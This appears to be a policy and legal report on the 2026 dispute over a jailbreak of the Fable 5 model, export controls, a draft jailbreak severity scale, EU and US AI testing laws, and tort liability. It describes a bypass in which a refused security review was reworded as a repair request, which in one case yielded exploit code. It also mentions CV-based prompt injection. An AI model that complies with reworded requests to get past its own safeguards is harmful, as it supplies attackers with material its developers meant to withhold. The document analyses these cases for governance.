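
Amazon did not publish its report at the time, so outsiders had to rely on the few people who had read it. The fullest account comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, whom Anthropic had asked for an opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert to have read the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with a reworded request to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

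Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, who find, repair and test flaws every day. She is well qualified to judge and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department itself. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and a second reader chosen by somebody else would have been useful. The administration reportedly objected that she was a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her technical points.

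Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter against the order, and about 100 security professionals signed it. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), they argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away from defenders is dangerous. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders lost, but not of what the researchers found.

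Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop includes the automatic generation of exploits, so in that case the bypass arguably got past the safety margin and into material that Anthropic did want to keep back. This helps the government's case a little, though the attacker would have gained almost nothing.

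Amazon's examples don't show whether the same technique would work on harder problems, which is the more important question. If the test code contains only flaws that weak models can also find, Fable 5 will look no more dangerous than a weak model, however much of its ability the bypass releases. A better experiment would apply the technique to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find and count how many Fable 5 reveals. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its published account describes no such experiment, and the government has not published one either.

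### The repair and what it cost

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter obtained by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

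It came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic is the only source for that figure and for CAISI's favourable verdict on the guardrails. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its announcement. If CAISI's verdict also covered the old guardrails, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of the guardrails whose reported failure had prompted the department's order.

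Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by the AI data company Mercor, offers an indirect estimate. On Mercor's software-engineering benchmark, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt after its return, down roughly 10 percentage points from June. Opus 4.8, which handles the requests that the classifier blocks, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead over it had shrunk by about half. Fable 5's results on other professional work hardly changed, which suggests that the classifier caused the drop. However, the benchmark doesn't count blocked requests, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how many there are.

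Anthropic did block the technique, so Moussouris's warning that it could not meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong. She was right that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. She also expects other American developers to make their guardrails oversensitive so that the government does not single them out.

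Anthropic's own account makes the repair hard to justify on safety grounds. If the technique gave access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work", blocking it added very little protection and made the product worse for programmers. The repair makes more sense if the government was right to fear what else the technique might give access to; otherwise, it mainly served to get the model back.

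### Is using a model an export?

The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. It has often sent such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

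Export law reached people inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. It fits best where a foreign employee handles a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. An ordinary customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights.

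After the letter became public on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that it fit poorly with the rules it cited. One of those rules concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, even allies. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which is a broader legal basis but still requires an export.

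The department's past interpretations make that difficult to show. In 2016 it said that having potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use.

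The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving access to the model may amount to releasing the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to software. Programmers write readable source code, and computers run a version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat access to a chatbot more strictly.

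Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a particular answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models, not any kind of answer. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the guardrails were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the legal argument again depends on how serious the bypass was.

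The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The government may therefore keep the power without a judge ever approving it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

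Critics also objected that the government had acted selectively. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the technique also worked on GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI faced no similar order. An administration official had told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the government. This distinction by capability is coherent, but it implies a licensing system, which the President's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the government also approved the partners for OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which began on 26 June.

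Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this intervention the worst version of it because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process. The disagreement is therefore more about what the government must show before overruling a developer than about whether it may do so.

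### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its guardrails, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new guardrails it builds in response, so that others can test them.
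- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The second commitment matters most for the next dispute, because under it officials should hear of a bypass first from Anthropic rather than from one of its investors. But Anthropic will decide which jailbreaks are "significant", and it set no deadline for telling anyone. The commitments also don't cover what happens if officials think a jailbreak is worse than Anthropic does.

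### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that both sides could describe severity in the same terms. It was inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
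|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
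| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

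An assessor may raise the computed level, for instance because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another open one. Nobody may lower it. This prevents a developer from explaining away an embarrassing score after computing it, but the developer can still choose low scores for the calculation, and a single zero for capability gain ends it.

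Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it then, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak led a model to Log4Shell today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

That is sensible for Log4Shell, since the publicity and scanners that made the discovery useless to attackers also helped defenders. It is less sensible when the tools that catch up are other AI models. If three companies' models could all find an unknown flaw in hospital software once jailbroken, each company might score its own jailbreak at zero because the other two models could do the same, even though every hospital would be in more danger than before. The draft would be safer if the comparison counted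 only what attackers can do without defeating someone else's guardrail.

On discoverability, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks if it is trivially easy to find. The bypass that Amazon reported was both confidential and simple. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but a developer could also keep its scores down by requiring silence in its bounty terms.

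### If the developer and the government disagree

In the June dispute, the rating would have depended almost entirely on who scored the capability gain, the first row of the scale. Anthropic had tests showing that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so it would have scored the gain at zero and the bypass at CJS-0. An official who suspected that the technique could unlock more would have given the gain a positive score. The remaining axes would then have counted, and they rate a simple technique that works on many pieces of code as more severe. The two assessors could have ended up several levels apart while following the same instructions. They could at least have used the scale to identify what to test next, which is whether the technique works on flaws that weaker models miss.

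Anthropic's draft does not specify who makes the final decision on severity. In practice the developer usually scores jailbreaks of its own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its incentive to play them down. They welcome the new scale and want other developers to help extend it beyond cybersecurity. They also propose that researchers who dispute a score should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrode the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the override would appear in published statistics. Those statistics would expose a company that habitually scored jailbreaks too low, but only after the event.

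CNAS would have the government decide how serious a bypass is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and assess it on four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the released material is and how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The government would then base its response on the assessment, with options ranging from a simple repair to identity checks on users to complete withdrawal.

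These agencies could compare models across the industry, so they could settle facts that no single company can. But they would not be neutral in every dispute. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and its staff might find it hard to tell a Secretary who had already acted that the jailbreak was minor. CNAS's plan would be stronger if it required the agencies to publish a summary of each assessment.

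Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, would prefer that the severity scale belong to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the answer, but it is reasonable to worry about developers owning the scale by which others judge them. The newsletter also warns against relying on any single number. US government agencies once set their deadlines for repairing software largely by CVSS severity scores, and have since moved to a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. Anthropic's four axes leave out what the model is connected to, even though the same jailbreak can be harmless in a customer-service chatbot and disastrous in an agent that controls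 a company's servers.

The parties also need a rule for the hours before a bypass has been scored, whoever does the scoring. In June the government saw two options, a repair that would take weeks or a complete withdrawal. A partial measure might have been enough, such as sending all security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8 while outside testers tried the technique on harder problems. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the change might have been quick, though it would have annoyed many programmers. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying similar preliminary measures immediately, but only once it has confirmed that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. In a dispute like the one in June, the two sides would be arguing about whether the jailbreak was that severe. In late November 2026 Anthropic's website still described the severity scale as an early draft.

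## What testing and auditing does the law require?

Anthropic largely decided for itself how to test Fable 5 before release and which private testers to invite. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Three of them, the European Union, California and New York, make large developers document their safety work, but none of the three requires an independent audit of a general-purpose chatbot's guardrails.

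| Law | Who must comply | Testing | Outside assessor | Report after a defeat | Maximum fine | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses or regulated products | Tests against thresholds the provider sets in advance | Only for some biometric systems and products | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
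| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Their developers | Documented adversarial testing | Not in the Act, but usually under a voluntary code | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| EU AI Act, ban on sexual imagery | Providers of systems that can generate it | None specified, but guardrails must be adequate | No | No report, but the provider must correct misuse | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
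| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | No, but the developer must disclose any use of one | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same developers | As in California | As in California | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No, from 1 January 2027 |

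For large companies, the higher of the two European figures is the limit.

### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a lift. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The same is true of a chatbot that answers general questions.

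Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The provider must protect it against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does, including through inputs designed to make the model fail. This would require suitable defences against prompt injection, such as a job applicant hiding an instruction in a CV that tells the screening software to rank it first. The article applies less clearly to jailbreaks, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and a jailbreaker may be a paying customer.

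Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider must test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. UK AISI also recommends defining these before testing, but the AI Act lets the provider choose the threshold. A provider can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

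Most providers will assess their own compliance. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's July 2026 regulation amending the Act. For AI built into a regulated product, existing product law determines whether the manufacturer needs one. The assessor is a notified body, as TÜV Rheinland was in the breast-implant case. Where the European Commission's AI Office supervises the system, the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, so the Commission's oversight only partly removes the conflict of interest.

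None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption could discourage repairs, because a provider that significantly redesigns an old system to fix a weak guardrail would take on all the new duties.

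Deployers will have lighter duties. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and report serious incidents. It does not have to run its own attacks on the guardrail, so an employer that buys the CV software can rely on the provider's tests unless it notices a problem.

### The most capable models

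Different rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 has applied to these models since August 2025. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires their developers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches.

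Article 55 does not specify how many hours testers must spend, how skilled they must be or what result is good enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. They may leave out the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the Code's process. They may also do so if they looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

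Both exceptions are understandable because few people can do the work. But the first relies on the developer's judgement that two models are similarly safe, and that judgement can be wrong about guardrails. For example, someone who compared Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 only in biology would have missed that the newer model yielded more universal jailbreaks overall.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The July 2026 amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither a code nor a European standard to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. That developer could argue that its own staff had tested the model well enough without outside testers.

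The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors. The amendments put it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU and order the company to give access to the system. If the company refuses a formally ordered inspection, the office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. An auditor appointed by the office could examine evidence that outside testers rarely see, such as a classifier's settings and logs. But the office decides when to use these powers, so a developer could go years without such an audit.

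Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. The Code sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers therefore do not have to report even a dangerous universal jailbreak as a serious incident if nobody has yet used it to cause such harm.

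### A product ban that depends on the guardrail

In one narrow area, European law makes a product's legality depend on how good its guardrails are. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it reliably, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

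The explanatory part of the law lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as examples of suitable measures. Under the June 2026 version of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider has to consider foreseeable ways around the guardrail that need no significant technical modification. A filter that stops only plainly worded requests would probably fail this test, since rewording is the first thing many attackers try.

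A single successful bypass does not make the product illegal. When someone reports one, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and the law penalises a provider that ignores known failures. It expects less of a provider that has published a model's weights than of one that runs an online service.

This is close to the reasoning behind FAR.AI's minimum standard, and both require somebody to decide what the state of the art is. The ban does not prescribe a test, but a provider would struggle to show that its measures work without testing them against attacks.

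Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A design studio may lawfully use a badly protected image generator for ordinary work, even if the generator accidentally produces some of that material. The provider therefore has the duty to build the guardrail, but the studio has little legal reason to choose a safer product.

### California and New York

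California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties, and all the penalties for breaking them, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies guardrails and decides whether they are adequate. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

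SB 53 does not require any particular test. A developer that promises 300 hours of adversarial testing by specialists in its framework violates the law if it skips them, but the state would find a violation much harder to prove if the developer had promised only an "appropriate" review. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that knew its biology classifier was failing could be fined for telling the public that it worked.

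The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and guardrails, and the report on each model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable safeguards and third-party auditing.

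Like the European rules, SB 53 does not require developers to report every bypass. They must report "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack to count as a catastrophic risk, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal jailbroke a chatbot and used its advice to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because a person directed the attack and the damage would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

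Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So before anyone is hurt, a developer may have to report that a model defeated its own guardrails, but not that a person did. This difference is hard to justify for a universal jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons, since the state would want to know about it before someone used it.

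SB 53 handles information that is already public better. It excludes such information from catastrophic risk only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot's instructions because a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones. Anthropic's draft severity scale would benefit from a similar rule.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish only anonymised totals, so a bank comparing two chatbots could not use them to find out which one had failed.

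New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions, including the narrow definition of an incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law left out the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

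New York is stricter in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that give them a reasonable belief it has occurred, so they cannot wait for a long internal investigation to confirm it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will oversee the law and can consider further reporting requirements, which could cover serious bypasses that have not yet caused harm. In both states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the RAISE Act expressly gives victims no right to sue for a violation.

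### Washington's voluntary framework

The federal government has no equivalent statute. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. As written, the framework is similar to the British approach, in which UK AISI tests leading models by agreement.

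In practice, American developers have had less choice. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 ten days later, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result works as a licensing system. That seems right for the leading developers, because a company that saw a competitor lose its main product for almost three weeks will hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary test.

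The framework is also hard for outsiders to assess. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy about attack methods is reasonable, but developers cannot prepare properly unless they know what officials test for and what results they accept. Customers need the same information to understand what the government's approval means.

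Members of Congress have made three major proposals to create a public system, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so a developer could not publish a bad test result and launch anyway. The protection this gave would depend on the standard for approval.

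The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would clearly fit a case in which an agent attacks a stranger's computer without instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker intends the harm but the developer does not, so the outcome would depend on how the final text defined "unintended". Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, the voluntary framework would remain in place well into 2028.

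### Testing, being audited and passing

Suppose a developer tests a new model thoroughly before launch and finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours. It describes the jailbreak accurately in its safety report and releases the model unchanged. A duty to test would not stop the release. A duty to be audited would let customers trust the report, but it would not strengthen the guardrail. Only a duty to pass the test would keep the model off the market until the developer had improved the guardrail.

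In California, the release would be lawful unless the developer's framework had promised something better, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague. New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed it. In Europe, the AI Office could argue that the developer had breached Article 55 by failing to mitigate a systemic risk. The Act gives no figure, so the two sides would have to argue about whether six hours was enough.

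China has tried setting numerical thresholds for refusals. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which its cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, told providers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of these questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Limiting both errors is sensible, because otherwise a provider could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. But the test has the usual weaknesses of a fixed list of questions, and the provider may run the assessment itself.

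A pass mark based on adaptive attacks would be more meaningful but much harder to write into law. A law that required guardrails to withstand every attack would ban almost every capable model. Legislators would instead have to decide how many hours of attack a guardrail should withstand, from which attackers and for which kinds of harm. They would also have to revise the number of hours as attacks improved, or give a regulator the power to do so.

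## Can a victim in the United States recover from the developer?

The safety laws in California and New York let the state fine a developer, but the fines do not compensate anyone. A person hurt after an attack has to rely mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges in each state have largely made case by case.

Suppose a man jailbreaks a chatbot, gets its help writing an attack program and uses the program to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient suffers brain damage during surgery as a result. She can sue the attacker, but he is unlikely to have the money for a lifetime of care, so her lawyers will consider suing the developer.

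To win in negligence, the victim has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused her injury. She can also claim that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. She has never used the chatbot or accepted its terms of service, so those terms can't cap her damages or send her to private arbitration. Her physical injury also gives her a stronger claim than the hospital, which may have lost only money. American courts seldom let anyone recover purely financial losses in negligence from a company with which they had no contract.

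### Did the developer owe her a duty?

American courts start from two rules. The first, which *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites from the third *Restatement of Torts*, is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. The second is that people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a hotel has with its guests. The patient will rely on the first rule and argue that the developer created the risk by running a system that writes attack programs for anyone who gets past its guardrail. The developer will rely on the second and argue that it only failed to stop a criminal.

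In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, much depends on which description a judge accepts. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about young athletes whom a coach had sexually abused, the state's supreme court held that a plaintiff must first show either a special relationship or that the defendant increased the risk. Judges then weigh policy considerations, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

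Victims and developers can each cite an older case. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained guns no duty of care in marketing and distribution, because the connection between the makers and the shooters was too remote.

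A developer that runs a model on its own computers is closer to the radio station because it processes every request the attacker makes and produces every answer, whereas a gun maker loses control of the gun once it sells it. A developer that has published its model's weights looks more like the gun maker. A court might still refuse to recognise a duty for fear of unlimited claims, but the patient has a good argument against the operator of an online chatbot.

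### How much care was reasonable?

A duty of care does not oblige a developer to prevent every jailbreak. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. He reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

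Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on a classifier that cuts the chance of attackers causing $200 million of harm from 4% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $8 million to $2 million. Leaving the classifier out would be careless, because it would reduce the expected loss by $6 million for $3 million.

The same calculation can show that a developer acted reasonably. If spending another $3 million would reduce the chance only from 1% to 0.8%, it would save an expected $400,000, and the developer could reasonably decline to spend it. The cost to honest users also counts. If the first classifier blocked so many harmless requests that programmers lost $4 million worth of work, its full cost would be $7 million, more than it saved.

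Nobody can measure the 4%, because adversarial testing does not show how likely a criminal is to try, succeed and hurt someone. If the true chances were 1% without the classifier and 0.25% with it, the saving would be only $1.5 million and the developer would have been right to leave it out. Jurors seldom do this calculation. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and lawyers can use the balance to argue about what that company would have done.

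Even if everyone got the numbers right, some victims would go uncompensated. A developer that bought only the first classifier took reasonable care, but third parties still face a 1% chance of harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne raises this problem for AI agents, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Some people would use strict liability instead.

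### Tests, industry practice and ignored reports

Because the probabilities are guesses, a trial would probably depend on more concrete evidence about the guardrail. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for how much care the people behind it took.

A comparison with competitors could be some of the patient's best evidence. If the attacker had used Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the patient could point out that hundreds of FAR.AI's fixed attacks reliably defeated that model while none defeated Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert witness could testify that better protection existed and that other companies could afford it. The comparison would help her much less if the attacker had invented a new jailbreak. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the developer could argue that even careful companies suffer bypasses.

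A developer that does what its competitors do has a stronger defence, but can still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews could have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A chatbot company therefore could not defend a weak classifier merely by showing that most other chatbots had a similar one.

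The most damaging evidence would be proof that the developer knew about a bypass and did not fix it. That would show the danger was foreseeable, and it may support punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The victim could seek this evidence through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A confidentiality agreement with a bug-bounty participant would not normally prevent that. Barton-Cooper says that xAI sent only an automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak in October 2025. If a criminal later used such a jailbreak to hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would want to know who at the company had read the report and what they did. A prompt investigation and a temporary restriction would help the developer's defense, even if the final repair took weeks.

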